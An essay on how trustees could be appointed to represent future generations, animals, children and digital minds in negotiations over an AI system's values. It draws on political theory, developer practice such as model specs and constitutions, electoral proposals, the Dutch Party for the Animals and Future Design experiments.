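# How to appoint trustees for future generations, animals, children and digital minds in negotiations over an AI's values

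## Who lacks a voice when an AI's values are negotiated, and how to judge an appointment

In an AI value negotiation, parties with different values settle what an AI system should aim at or respect. The parties might be states, companies, religious communities or the users of a chatbot. They might bargain clause by clause, vote, or let someone combine their separate answers into one. The result will also affect groups that cannot attend: people who will be born in the next century, animals, young children, and perhaps digital minds (AI systems or simulated minds that may have interests of their own). A voiceless party is a group that a decision affects but that can neither take part in it nor choose its own agent. A trustee is a person or body that speaks and bargains for a voiceless party and has a duty to serve its interests.

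The voiceless party cannot choose its own trustee, so someone else has to. How they choose strongly influences who is appointed and whom that person will want to please.

### Proposals for a negotiation, and what developers do now

Much of the theory starts from the fact that people disagree about values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value, so anyone who built the "true" morality into a powerful AI would be imposing it on everyone who rejects it. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. One candidate is the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which the parties keep their own religions and philosophies and agree only on principles for a single subject, each for their own reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Another candidate is Rawls's veil of ignorance,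 behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel also considers learning values from the combined behaviour of large numbers of people, but objects that somebody must still decide whose behaviour to include in the data.

Gabriel writes that an AI aligned with principles could take account of animal welfare and of the moral claims of people not yet born. But in his account animals and future people are only discussed, while the people who reach the consensus are alive and able to argue. A veil of ignorance could in theory also hide the chooser's generation or species, but the version he describes hides only moral beliefs and social position, and someone present would have to decide to extend it.

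Current practice is much simpler than this. A developer writes a document describing how its models should behave, trains the models towards it, and sometimes asks outsiders for their views. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its document, the Model Spec, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final wording, with public feedback as one input among several. The latest revision, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, arranges the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* summarises this as the intent of users, developers and OpenAI. Another of the values, care, extends to the circumstances of those affected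 by the model's work. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

OpenAI has also run a consultation, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, and explained the rankings. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's existing Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, researchers and an automated procedure drafted changes to the Spec. OpenAI reviewed these internally, adopting some, deferring others and setting the rest aside. It was less likely to adopt changes that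 affected higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants.

OpenAI lists as a limitation that survey participants judged each behaviour in isolation. This matters for parties without a voice because participants could, for instance, give a view on erotica without considering children's safety. Staff could raise children's safety afterwards, during the internal review, but nobody in the survey had the job of doing so.

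Anthropic's equivalent document is the constitution for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits a handful of named authors, "several Claude models, and many other contributors". More than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic has been open that this is not a constitution in the legal sense of one "flowing from the governed". The company has since held talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and says these talks "might inform" the constitution's content (Anthropic, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, 2026). An earlier experiment gave outsiders a more definite role. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024)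 identified a target population, gathered principles from it, and trained and evaluated a model on the result. Such a procedure excludes future people, animals and infants at the first step, because they cannot belong to a population that answers questions.

None of these accounts of drafting, reviewing and consulting mentions a seat or spokesman for future people, animals, children or digital minds. A reviewer may well have brought up animals or children, but that is different from having a mandate to bargain for them. The documents do contain rules about some of these groups. OpenAI has a set of principles for users under 18. Askell and colleagues distinguish "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from third parties whose interests it should merely take into account. That distinction concerns conversations with Claude, but it applies equally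 to drafting such documents, where a group's interests can be counted without the group having any say in how much they count.

### What each of the four parties lacks

Future people do not exist yet, so no one can consult them, and by the time they can complain, it will be too late to hold the trustee accountable. If the AI whose values are being negotiated goes on to educate and advise people for decades, it will also help form the opinions by which later generations judge the bargain.

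Animals exist now, and their behaviour shows a fair amount about what they seek and avoid, but they cannot instruct an agent. No animal can read a draft clause, say which concession it would rather make, or dismiss a trustee who represents it poorly.

Children can partly speak for themselves, depending on their age. A fourteen-year-old can tell a lawyer what she wants and why, but a baby can't. Both will probably grow up to have opinions about how they were treated, so a trustee who acts for an eight-year-old in 2026 may have to answer to that same person in 2036, who will then be eighteen and may have read the file.

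Digital minds may turn out to be the most articulate of the four. An AI system can already comment on a draft, and Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for input on the constitution, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports. The trouble is that the maker has shaped what the system wants and what it says about it. (Developers also disagree over whether there is anyone there to represent: Harvard Gazette contrasts Anthropic's professed uncertainty about Claude's moral status with a Microsoft code that rejects the idea of AI welfare.)

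### The parts of an appointment

An appointment has several parts, and different people can control each one. *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024) identifies 25 public bodies that speak for future generations in liberal democracies. It borrows a scheme from the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, in which an appointing body uses a selection rule to make the final choice of representative from an eligible pool.

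The nominator, who draws up the list of candidates, should be treated as a separate, fourth part. Rehfeld's scheme includes nomination in the decision rule, where it is easy to overlook. If 500 people qualify and a committee puts forward two, the committee has ruled out 498 and the appointing body will rule out one. The former Israeli law on a commissioner for future generations, which Rose describes, has all four parts.

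| Part | Rehfeld's term | The Israeli commissioner |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible pool | Qualified set | Resident citizens with a relevant degree and at least five years' work in the field, out of politics for two years, with no disqualifying conviction |
| Nominator | (part of the decision rule) | A public committee, which examines the candidates and names at least two |
| Selection rule | Decision rule | At least four committee members must back each nominee; the appointment needs the agreement of a parliamentary committee |
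| Appointing body | Selection agent | The speaker of the Knesset, Israel's parliament |

The speaker also appointed the public committee, under rules in the statute. So the same office made the final choice and helped decide who would draw up the list.

Rehfeld also holds that somebody is a representative when the relevant audience judges that this person stands in for the group. For the bodies in Rose's survey, that audience is the parliament or the government, whose recognition is both necessary and sufficient; the represented have no say. In an AI value negotiation, the audience would presumably be the other negotiators and the developer. A trustee would have no seat without their recognition, and anyone they did recognise would represent the voiceless party in Rehfeld's sense, even if the selection rule was a bad one. His account describes who counts as a representative and leaves open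 whether anyone ought to be content with the choice.

### Legitimacy, competence and control

Legitimacy is about why the trustee should be accepted by the negotiators who will have to give something up at the trustee's request, and by the voiceless party itself, so far as anyone can guess its view. Competence requires both knowledge of the party's interests and motivation to advance them. A trustee can easily have one without the other. For example, a leading zoologist may not much care what happens to hens, and a devoted campaigner may misread a technical clause that determines how hens are treated.

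Control is about whose preferences actually decide the choice of trustee. This may not be whoever the rules suggest, since the power can lie with those who define the pool of candidates, draw up the list, or decide on reappointment and pay. A problem with control can spoil an appointment that looks fine in every other respect. For example, a developer could appoint a learned and sincere ethicist because it expects her to ask for little.

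The philosopher Simon Caney proposes another checklist for judging institutions for future generations: their moral legitimacy, their effectiveness, how likely they are to last, and how likely they are to be set up. In *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, Byskov and Hyams take up his list and concentrate on moral legitimacy. They expect it to go with effectiveness, because having the right people in the role contributes to both. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides which people are right for the role.

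### The test of hypothetical acceptance

Byskov and Hyams start from the political theorist Michael Saward, who describes representation as a claim to stand for a group, which the group's members can accept or reject. Saward objects to the conventional view that to represent a group is to convey information about it and its interests, because this leaves the group little room to say that the information is wrong. Byskov and Hyams take from this an acceptance criterion, under which a representative's claim succeeds only if the members of the group accept that this person acts for them.

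People who do not exist can't accept anything. One could conclude that nobody can legitimately represent them. Byskov and Hyams prefer to weaken the criterion where acceptance is impossible and to keep it everywhere else. A legitimate representative of future generations, they propose, must be willing and able to represent their interests in such a way that we can reasonably expect them to approve, if they were able to. This is the test of hypothetical acceptance. (Saward himself, they note, allows for hypothetical consent.)

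They give two reasons for using a hypothetical test. The weaker is that it is better than having no test, which is the present situation. The stronger is an analogy with medicine. When a patient is unconscious, a close relative may consent to treatment, but has to decide based on what the patient would have agreed to.

The analogy is helpful, but it somewhat overstates what a trustee can know. A relative has known the patient for years and can draw on what the patient said and did. No such record exists for someone born in 2150, let alone for a whole population of people who will disagree with one another.

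The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised an older and deeper objection, arguing against Rawls that hypothetical agreement is not in itself a reason to adopt an arrangement. If an arrangement is fair, its fairness is the reason to adopt it, whether or not people would have agreed to it. Byskov and Hyams don't take sides, but they say that anyone who agrees with Dworkin can read their test as requiring representation to aim at fair consideration of future people's interests. This is close to the duty that a fiduciary owes to a beneficiary who cannot choose, such as a child. They can probably stay neutral on climate planning, but they could not do so if the test were applied to animals, as discussed below.

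In this form, the test is nearly useless for choosing a trustee, because every candidate can claim that future generations would approve and nobody can check. So Byskov and Hyams derive from it two criteria that an appointing body could apply.

Their epistemic criterion is that a representative must have lived, to a reasonable degree, with the adverse effects of climate change or with hazards it is likely to make worse. A representative can hire scientists for scientific knowledge, they argue, but someone who has never lived without clean water or lost a house to a flood will find it much harder to learn what that is like after being appointed.

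To meet the motivational criterion, a representative must be motivated enough to represent future people fairly against present ones. This is hard to judge because a post with status will attract people who feign concern. Byskov and Hyams propose ignoring what candidates profess and relying on psychology instead. According to Daniel Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathy for a group reliably predicts willingness to help it, and other studies suggest that similar experience often produces empathy. The motivational criterion therefore leads to the same people as the epistemic one. They conclude that members of communities already suffering from climate change should represent future generations on climate policy.

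Two of the studies that Byskov and Hyams cite on similar experience concern empathy with rape victims, who are living people whose suffering an observer can picture. Flood survivors may feel something comparable for strangers a century away, but the studies don't show that they do. Byskov and Hyams also cite the psychologist Paul Bloom, who has argued that empathy breeds bias and favouritism.

Byskov and Hyams answer three objections to the proposal. The first is that representatives chosen to please future people will neglect present ones. They reply that this confuses representation with policy. The institution should balance the generations through how much power it gives each side's representatives, and the choice of person need not reflect that balance. This looks like the strongest of their replies, and it applies with little change to a negotiation over an AI's values, where a trustee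 can be openly partisan provided the bargaining rules give the other parties fair weight.

Another worry is short-termism. People whose homes are flooding now may want compensation and sea walls, perhaps funded by debt that later generations will have to service. Byskov and Hyams answer that present and future interests often coincide, since reducing inequality, for instance, makes people less vulnerable both now and later, and that empathy will restrain the representatives when those interests conflict. They do conflict in the debt case, so the answer there depends entirely on empathy, which is the least certain part of the argument.

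The remaining objection is that climate harm is concentrated in certain countries, so others might have to import their representatives. The reply is to appoint at two levels. Each country would choose representatives from its own hardest-hit residents, and an international body could give extra weight to those who suffer most globally. Almost every country has residents who have been badly affected (the example given is the floods in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands). For an AI system with users all over the world, the international level seems more relevant.

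It is less clear who has the relevant experience when the subject is an AI's values. Byskov and Hyams confine their argument to climate, and favour different representatives for different issues. Perhaps the closest experience to what future people risk from an AI with badly chosen values is living under rules that others fixed long ago and nobody can now amend. Some living communities know a good deal about that. But this is a guess about which harm matters most, and whoever makes it largely determines who is eligible to be a representative.

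### The test applied to animals and digital minds

The test's condition "if they were able to" is harder to apply beyond future humans. For a person born in 2150, we only have to imagine her alive a little earlier than she will be. But a hen that could assess a trustee's record would be so unlike a hen that her approval would tell us little about what hens need. So for animals, only the reading that follows Dworkin seems usable. On that reading, the trustee must give their interests fair consideration, and talk of their approval is shorthand for that.

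The epistemic criterion is no easier to meet for animals. Humans share pain, hunger and fear with many animals, but nobody has lived as a caged hen. Byskov and Hyams hold that the relevant kind of understanding comes reliably only from similar experience, which, read strictly, rules out every human candidate. A looser reading would favour people who spend their days close to animals, such as vets, sanctuary workers and farmers, though farmers' income may depend on the practices under negotiation. A representative of future people could hire scientific experts to supply part of the knowledge needed, but a representative of animals would have to rely mostly on scientific knowledge.

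Shared experience was supposed to supply knowledge and to save the appointing body from having to trust candidates who say they care. Without it, the appointing body also loses this less obvious protection against insincerity. The natural substitute is a long record of demanding work for animals, since few people would spend twenty years pretending. But relying on such a record tilts the pool towards committed advocates, and other negotiators may not share their views on what animals are owed.

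Digital minds, it seems, could be asked directly whether they accept a trustee, without the hypothetical test, but their answers may only reflect their training. A developer could, deliberately or not, produce a system that approves of whichever trustee the developer prefers. Parents and schools also shape people's opinions, but they seldom do so while negotiating against them. Asking what the system would say without its developer's influence doesn't help much either, because there is no earlier, untrained character to consult.

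Judged by experience, the best candidates to speak for an AI system would be other AI systems. Only they might know at first hand what it is like to be retrained or to run as many copies at once, if it is like anything. But a trustee made by the same developer would bring that developer's influence to both sides of the negotiation, and one made by a competitor would bring in a rival's influence. It is therefore hardest to say who controls the choice for the candidates who best meet the epistemic criterion.

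## Election by present citizens or by a chosen electorate

An elected representative normally gets her authority from the votes of the people she represents. If a party cannot vote, other people have to elect its trustee, either all present citizens or a smaller group designated by law.

### Dobson's restricted electorate

The political theorist Andrew Dobson argued for a smaller electorate in 1996. Ekeli (2016), in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, reconstructs his proposal to criticise it. Parliament would reserve some seats for representatives of future generations, who could introduce bills and vote on them like any other member. Dobson doesn't specify how many seats, so Ekeli assumes 5 or 10 per cent. Only members of what Dobson calls the "environmental sustainability lobby" (environmentalists and their organisations) could stand or vote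 in elections for these seats. At the next election, the same voters would remove representatives who had done badly.

So the environmental movement supplies both the candidates and the voters. Other citizens are excluded because politicians who want re-election serve the people who can vote for them. If all adults voted for the reserved seats, a trustee might back a fuel tax whose benefits would mostly arrive after 2080. The people paying the tax would decide whether she kept her seat, while most of those who stood to gain would not have been born, so she would soon learn to ask for less. A lottery would solve this by removing re-election. Dobson prefers to keep re-election and restrict the vote to people who, he assumes, care about the interests of future generations.

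Ekeli finds two sources of legitimacy in having environmentalists elect the trustees, namely that they care about posterity and that they know about the environment. Both are assumptions about the movement as a whole. Dobson accepts membership of the cause as sufficient evidence, whereas Byskov and Hyams ask for experience of the relevant harm. Like any other voters, environmentalists can see how a trustee speaks and votes in 2026 but not what happens to people in 2150, so her re-election shows mainly that she has satisfied them.

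### Two votes, one movement, a few seats

Ekeli's simplest objection is that environmentalists would each have two votes, one for the reserved seats and one for the ordinary ones, while everyone else would have one. Dobson anticipated this objection and suggests environmentalists could give up their ordinary vote. He thinks they might agree, since a vote for future generations is also largely a vote for the present policies they favour.

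Ekeli accepts that this might solve the problem. It works only if the share of seats reserved matches the share of citizens who make the swap. If 2% of citizens fill 10% of the seats, each of their votes counts more than five times as much as anyone else's. If 15% of citizens make the swap and get 5% of the seats, they harm their own cause, because ordinary parties no longer have a reason to appeal to them.

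His objection to the monopoly is more fundamental. Environmentalists are not the only people who care about posterity, and some of the issues that matter to it, such as budget deficits and public pensions, have little to do with the environment. People also disagree reasonably about what would be best for future generations, and Dobson's rule settles which side gets to speak for them before any public debate. The law could admit other groups to the electorate, such as pension economists or youth organisations. That would make the electorate less narrow, but parliament would then have to decide which groups really cared about the future, and each group would have an interest in the answer.

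Ekeli's last objection is that the trustees would be too few to stop a short-sighted majority. He concedes that they could trade votes, giving way on issues they thought minor in return for support on vital ones. They could also raise facts and proposals that nobody else would, and he thinks the number of seats matters much less for that. This seems right for a parliament whose members are still making up their minds. It applies less to a negotiation where the other parties arrive with instructions, as companies or states settling an AI's values probably would.

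### Ekeli's alternative: any third of the legislature

Ekeli would rather do without special trustees. Under his model, all citizens elect an ordinary parliament, and any third of its members who believe that a bill would seriously harm posterity can either postpone its final passage until after the next election or demand a referendum. The referendum must take place at least a year later so that voters have time to inform themselves, and he suggests an upper limit of two years.

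The minority must first present a plausible case that the bill would do such harm. The burden of proof then shifts to those who deny it. If the two sides can't agree, a constitutional court decides, and it can refuse the request if it finds the case unconvincing or suspects a tactical manoeuvre. The majority still has the final say on the bill, in parliament or in the referendum. But delay is a burden on the majority, and Ekeli expects majorities to take more notice of a minority that can impose it.

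This removes the question of who deserves a reserved seat, but it brings back the problem Dobson was trying to escape, because every member who might use these powers depends on living voters for re-election. Ekeli admits that the powers are of little use if a short-sighted two-thirds majority becomes more or less permanent, and that a minority could invoke future generations to block a bill it dislikes for other reasons. He relies on the court, and on voters punishing open abuse, to limit such abuse, and adds that even an abusive request might start a useful debate. A good deal of control therefore passes to the judges and to whoever appoints them.

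Another limit of the model is that a minority can delay a new law but can't force parliament to change an old one. This matters more for animals than for future people, because delay protects a party whose main danger is a reckless bill but does nothing for one already badly off under existing law, as caged hens arguably are. Likewise, in a negotiation over an AI's values, a third of the delegates could delay a bad clause, but people would meanwhile go on using an AI trained on the old clauses.

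Other critics of reserved seats would let the whole electorate choose. Wallimann-Helmer, in *Representing Future Generations or Citizens' Interests in Sustainable Development?*, sets two conditions for legitimate representation: the people who select the representatives must also be the ones who accept them and hold them to account, and all of those people must have an equal opportunity to become representatives. Seats for future generations fail the first condition because the represented do not exist yet, a problem the test of hypothetical acceptance was meant to get around. They fail the second if only environmentalists may stand. He therefore considers seats for living citizens' own interest in sustainable development, filled by all citizens. These would meet both conditions, but he acknowledges the serious drawback that parliament would represent only the visions of sustainability that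 living people already endorse.

### The Dutch Party for the Animals

The Dutch parliament has no seats reserved for animals, but anyone can found a party for them. A party needs only 0.67% of the national vote to win one of the 150 seats in the lower house, according to *Centrist D66 party makes huge gains in Dutch election* (2025). The Party for the Animals, founded in 2002, entered parliament in 2006 with 179,988 votes (1.8%) and two seats, according to the biographical article *Esther Ouwehand*. The party reported winning six seats in 2021, its best result up to then. It held three going into the election of 29 October 2025 and kept them with 2.08% of the vote, according to *2025 Dutch general election*.

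The Dutch Party for the Animals comes close to the revised version of Dobson's scheme. Each Dutch voter has one vote, and someone who gives it to the party gives up the chance to use it on taxes or housing. The voters who choose to do this are the electorate for animals, so no official has to decide who truly cares about them. The drawback is that the animals' share of the seats depends on how many people are willing to vote this way. Even at its peak the party had 4% of the house, less than the lower of Ekeli's two assumed figures for reserved seats. To use his one-third rule today, it would need the support of 47 members of other parties.

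Two or three members can still change what the others talk about. *Imitating the newcomer* (Otjes, 2012) examines how established Dutch parties respond to new ones. It measures attention as the percentage of parliamentary speech that the established parties devoted to an issue. Their attention to agriculture was low and flat before the 2006 election and rose sharply after it. Otjes considers other explanations. Farming's shrinking share of the economy would suggest less attention. An outbreak of Q fever, a government paper on animal welfare and a citizens' initiative on livestock would all suggest more, but most of that came in 2007 and 2008, and he finds that the rise began at the end of 2006.

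The party worked hard for this. Its leader at the time, Marianne Thieme, closed every plenary speech by calling for an end to industrial agriculture, and the agriculture ministry took on extra civil servants to answer the party's questions. When the party tried to introduce sixty motions in one budget debate, a member of another party said loudly that he was going home.

The other parties did not change sides, though. Otjes ranks them by their votes on agriculture and finds nearly the same order before and after 2006, with the new party at the far left end. But the share of unanimous votes on agriculture dropped from 19% to 3%. Some of that drop may simply reflect the motions, which forced members to vote on matters that had never come up before.

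A later article, *The Hobbyhorse of the Party for the Animals* (Otjes, 2016), concludes that the party very likely caused the rise in attention, through a conflict with the established parties over how to frame the debate on farming. The timing supports this conclusion, but the evidence comes from one party entering one parliament, and the same election changed much else about that parliament.

A trustee in a negotiation needs to win concessions as well as be heard. *Party Politics for Animal Advocacy*, a review of animal parties, finds that they usually get 0–3% of the vote and that small policy wins, such as bans on particular kinds of hunting, seem quite common. It also describes their influence on other parties as positive and meaningful, but warns that this influence is notoriously hard to measure.

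According to *Party for the Animals*, the party's programme also changed, from the single issue of animal rights to a broader left-wing ecological platform. After the 2021 election Ouwehand, by then the party's leader, said the most important thing was for the earth to remain liveable "for humans and animals". The members may have concluded that a warming climate is the worst threat to animals, or they may have wanted to appeal to their voters, who are all human. Election results can't show which motive led to the change, and animals have no way to object if it was the second.

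Some theorists deny that this counts as representation. Hanna Pitkin held that a politician who acts for beings unable to judge her is taking care of them, as parents do their children. In *The open society and its animals*, Vink (2019) replies with Joel Feinberg's argument that trustees and attorneys act for small children who can't give instructions, and that nothing in the idea of representation rules this out. The trustee only has to be able to judge the animals' interests better than at random. On this view, though, almost everything depends on the trustee's judgement, and Vink leaves open who should review the work of permanent animal representatives. In the Dutch case, about 2% of voters review the representatives' work.

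### Parents who vote for their children

Proxy voting for children instead uses parenthood as the test of who cares. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed giving every child a vote, with each parent casting half of it. He worried that as a country's voters age, its government favours pensioners over families. Politicians and scholars have since debated the idea in Germany, Hungary, Austria and Japan, but no country had tried it as of 2015, according to *Hearing the voice of future generations* (Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo, 2015).

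Letting parents vote on behalf of their children is simple to administer, because officials already know who each child's parents are and nobody has to compare the sincerity of rival movements. The rule assumes that parents want what is good for their children and know them better than anyone else does. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), two American legal scholars, defend the proposal, arguing that parents should represent their children at the polls.

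Stephanopoulos (2025) argues that letting parents vote on their children's behalf would remove only part of the mismatch between what governments do and what children want, because parents' politics differ from their children's. American parents lean more Republican than their children, are more conservative and, being older, are less willing to make sacrifices now for benefits much later. He would instead give more weight to young adults' votes, according to how many children live nearby. In an average district, each vote cast by someone aged 18 to 29 would count 1.7 times. Fishkin would lower the voting age to fourteen and make no provision for younger children.

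These proposals partly reflect different ideas of what a child's vote is for. A twenty-year-old may well be closer in opinion to a sixteen-year-old than a fifty-year-old parent is, which matters if the vote should express what the child thinks. It matters less if the vote should serve what the child needs, and a two-year-old has no political opinions to match. Youth also isn't an obvious qualification for protecting long-term interests. *Representing the Future* (Campos, 2020) cites evidence that young adults think more in terms of urgency and take more risks than older adults.

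Campos also objects to parental votes. Large families would gain power, and if the law also took votes away from the old, as some have suggested, middle-aged adults would cast all the ballots. He doubts that parents would separate their children's interests from their own, and if they didn't, the extra ballot would only duplicate the first.

Whether parents would cast a child's vote the same way as their own is partly an empirical question, and there is little evidence. Stephanopoulos's pessimism depends on assuming they would. The economist Reiko Aoki surveyed Japanese respondents about casting one vote for themselves and one for their child, and some voted differently for the child, though the difference was not drastic.

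Kamijo and colleagues tested something similar in a laboratory, with 111 students and real money. They put the students into groups of three, two of whom played the present generation and voted. The third played the future generation and could only wait. The voters chose between three divisions of money. Under the selfish option each of them received 700 yen and the person without a vote received 300. The equal option gave everyone 500, and the generous one gave the voters 300 each and the future person 700. (A second set of sessions doubled the stakes.)

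Everyone first voted under ordinary rules. Then one voter in each group received a second vote and was asked, but not required, to use it on behalf of the future person.

The overall share of votes for the selfish option did not change significantly, but the two kinds of voter behaved quite differently. Of the 30 double voters who had chosen the selfish option in the ordinary round, 14 now cast at least one vote for a division that was better for the future person, and 16 cast both votes for the selfish option. Men cast both votes for the selfish option more often than women did (12 of 21, against 4 of 16).

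But 10 of the 18 single voters who had been considerate in the ordinary round switched to the selfish option once their partner had the extra vote. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that these people may have been trying to balance the result, or may have felt less motivated to be generous because they had fewer votes.

The numbers are small, and no group voted twice under ordinary rules, so some of the 10 might have switched anyway. The students were also strangers to the person they voted for, and Kamijo and colleagues expect real parents to do better. Even so, the switching suggests a risk for any negotiation that adds a trustee, because a delegate who would have considered animals may feel that this is now the trustee's job.

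The experiment also shows that a proxy vote can do little on its own. If a double voter followed the request and cast one vote for herself and one for the future person, the selfish option would still win two to one when her own vote and her partner's both went to it. The future person's option could win only if her partner voted for it too, or if she gave up her own interest and cast both votes for it.

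### Who draws up the electoral roll

In all these schemes, the rule about who may vote matters most. Ballots and re-election can make a trustee responsive to her voters, whether or not those voters resemble the voiceless party. If parliament gives the vote to environmentalists, for example, the trustee for the future will probably spend her time on climate and leave pensions to others, whereas an electorate of parents will press her about schools.

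An electoral roll for animals would be harder to draw up than either of these. One could follow Dobson and enrol the members of animal organisations, but those organisations want different things. A conservation group may favour killing introduced predators to save a rare bird, which an animal-rights group would oppose. Dobson also wanted proxies for non-human animals, and Saward (2006), in *Representation*, points out how much he left these proxies to decide, including which animals to represent, and to what extent, by debating a "hierarchy of moral considerability". Dobson also describes a species as having interests, which are met when it has the conditions to survive and flourish. Saward argues that such descriptions partly create the constituency they claim to speak for. A trustee who thought in terms of species might not speak up for hens, because they are in no danger of dying out.

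People can also join an organisation just to get a vote. If a subscription to an animal charity came with a vote on the animals' trustee, a meat company could pay for its staff to subscribe. Keeping these members out would require a test of sincerity, and whoever wrote the test would strongly influence who won.

Each animal's vote could instead go to its keeper, as a child's would go to its parents. Pet owners might vote conscientiously. But a poultry farmer with 50,000 birds would have 50,000 votes, and farmers as a group would easily choose the trustee who was supposed to bargain with them on the animals' behalf. The parental rule depends on parents loving their children, and keeping an animal is not evidence of similar love.

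The Dutch method of letting voters enrol themselves looks better. In a public consultation on an AI's values, each participant could have one vote and give it either to a representative of people like herself or to a trustee for animals. Nobody would have to certify that she cared about animals, and choosing their trustee would mean giving up her vote for her own representative. If 2% of participants voted on behalf of animals, as in the Netherlands, about 20 people would appoint the trustee in a consultation the size of OpenAI's (about 1,000 people). A company that recruited the participants itself, as OpenAI did, would also still decide who could vote.

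If AI systems voted for their own trustee, the developer would usually still control who could vote, even though it is itself a party to the negotiation. Someone would also have to decide whether a thousand copies of one model get a thousand votes or one. If each copy gets a vote, the developer could change the result by starting more copies before the election.

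## Ordinary people chosen by lot to speak for the future

A trustee chosen by lottery, a method called sortition, owes her seat to nobody. No electorate can remove her for asking too much, and a company that wants a friendly trustee can't know in advance whom to befriend. Sortition also avoids the argument over Dobson's electorate, since nobody has to decide which voters truly care about the future, but it doesn't ensure that the trustee cares about it either.

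An organiser can draw by lot one person to be the trustee, a panel of perhaps thirty people who act as trustee together, or a jury that interviews candidates and appoints one. If only one person is drawn, that person has to be suitable. A panel can still work with a few unsuitable members, and jurors only need to recognise a good candidate.

### One student in three speaks for later groups

Much of the evidence on trustees drawn by lot comes from Future Design, a Japanese research movement. Researchers mainly from Osaka University started it in 2012, according to RIETI's *How to Represent the Interests of Future Generations Now?*, and its leading advocate is Tatsuyoshi Saijo of Kochi University of Technology. In its central method, called the "imaginary future generation", organisers ask one or more people to speak in a discussion for those not yet born.

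Saijo and Kamijo, who also worked together on the double-vote experiment, tried this with two colleagues in 2014. Kuo, Wu and colleagues credit them with the first evidence that it can make decisions fairer between generations (*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*, 2026).

The players were 180 students in groups of three. Five groups formed a chain, each representing one generation, and chose in turn. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to divide the one it chose. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). RSA's *Can people be encouraged to take the needs of their distant descendants* (2021) gives these sums as $36 and $27. Choosing A reduced both sums by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. Five groups that always chose B would earn 13,500 yen in total.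 If they always chose A, they would earn only 9,000 yen, with 3,600 going to the first group and nothing to the last.

In seven of the twelve chains, one of the three cards that assigned students to a group carried an extra mark. The student who drew it had to tell the others and negotiate for later groups rather than for herself. Her pay still depended on what her own group chose and the share the others agreed to give her. The other five chains had no representative.

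Without a representative, 7 of 25 groups (28%) chose the sustainable option B, compared with 21 of 35 (60%) with one. The researchers recorded the discussions and coded which option each student favoured at the end. Among the representatives, 23 of 33 favoured B. So did 36 of the 67 other students in their groups (54%), compared with 21 of 75 students in groups without a representative (28%). The effect therefore went beyond the representatives' own preferences. They may have persuaded the others or made it embarrassing to be openly selfish.

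However, 10 of the 33 people randomly assigned to be representatives ended up favouring the selfish option, even though their instructions told them whom to speak for. A failure rate of about 30% would be worrying in a real negotiation with a single trustee.

A questionnaire afterwards identified students who tend to share generously. Among groups made up of three such students, about half chose B, with or without a representative. The other groups chose B more often when they had a representative. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to include a trustee in negotiations among self-interested parties, though students dividing 3,600 yen had little to lose by giving way.

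Kamijo and colleagues warn that the students may have done what they thought their professors wanted. The students could also see members of the next group in the waiting room, whereas negotiators can't see people who haven't been born. Later groups could read the earlier choices in their chain on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions were not independent. Perhaps most important here, the representative was one of three people, and one trustee among thirty delegates would probably have much less influence.

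### Dhaka, the villages and later variations

Shahrier, Kotani and Saijo (2016), in *Intergenerational sustainability and the degree of capitalism in the society*, ran the game in Bangladesh with 504 people, half in the capital, Dhaka, and half in farming villages. They gave half the groups in each place a randomly drawn representative of later generations.

In Dhaka, the representative made no difference. In the villages, 36 of 42 groups with a representative chose the sustainable option, compared with 31 of 42 groups without one. Kuo and colleagues call the village effect significant, but on these counts alone, a gap of five groups could easily be due to chance.

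The difference between villagers and city dwellers was much larger than any effect the representative had. In the villages, 67 of 84 groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 25 of 84 in Dhaka. The published version, *Intergenerational sustainability dilemma and the degree of capitalism in societies* (2017), concludes that capitalistic societies will need a stronger mechanism.

That may be right, but people in Dhaka were not unusually selfish. About 30% of their groups chose the sustainable option, much like the Kochi students without a representative, so there was just as much room for improvement. But the representative in Kochi had to speak for later groups and not for herself, while the one in Bangladesh had the weaker mandate of thinking about later generations as well as her own. The Bangladeshi groups also had five minutes to talk instead of ten. Either difference might explain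 part of the failure. Anyone drafting a trustee's remit for an AI value negotiation would do well to copy the Kochi version and leave the balancing of interests to the bargaining rules.

Some later studies use no representative and instead ask every participant to imagine the future. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) had individuals play a one-person version of the game. Each player first took the place of the next generation and said what they would ask of the present one, then returned to the present and made their choice. According to Kuo and colleagues, this made a sustainable choice 15.8% more likely.

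Kuo and colleagues ran an online survey in Taiwan at the end of 2021. Half the respondents first answered five open questions about future people. They were 11% more likely than the rest to prefer a carbon tax to the existing scheme, which has no tax. But the same article cites a study in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. Asking people to think about future generations seems to work in some settings and not in others, and nobody has a good explanation yet for the difference.

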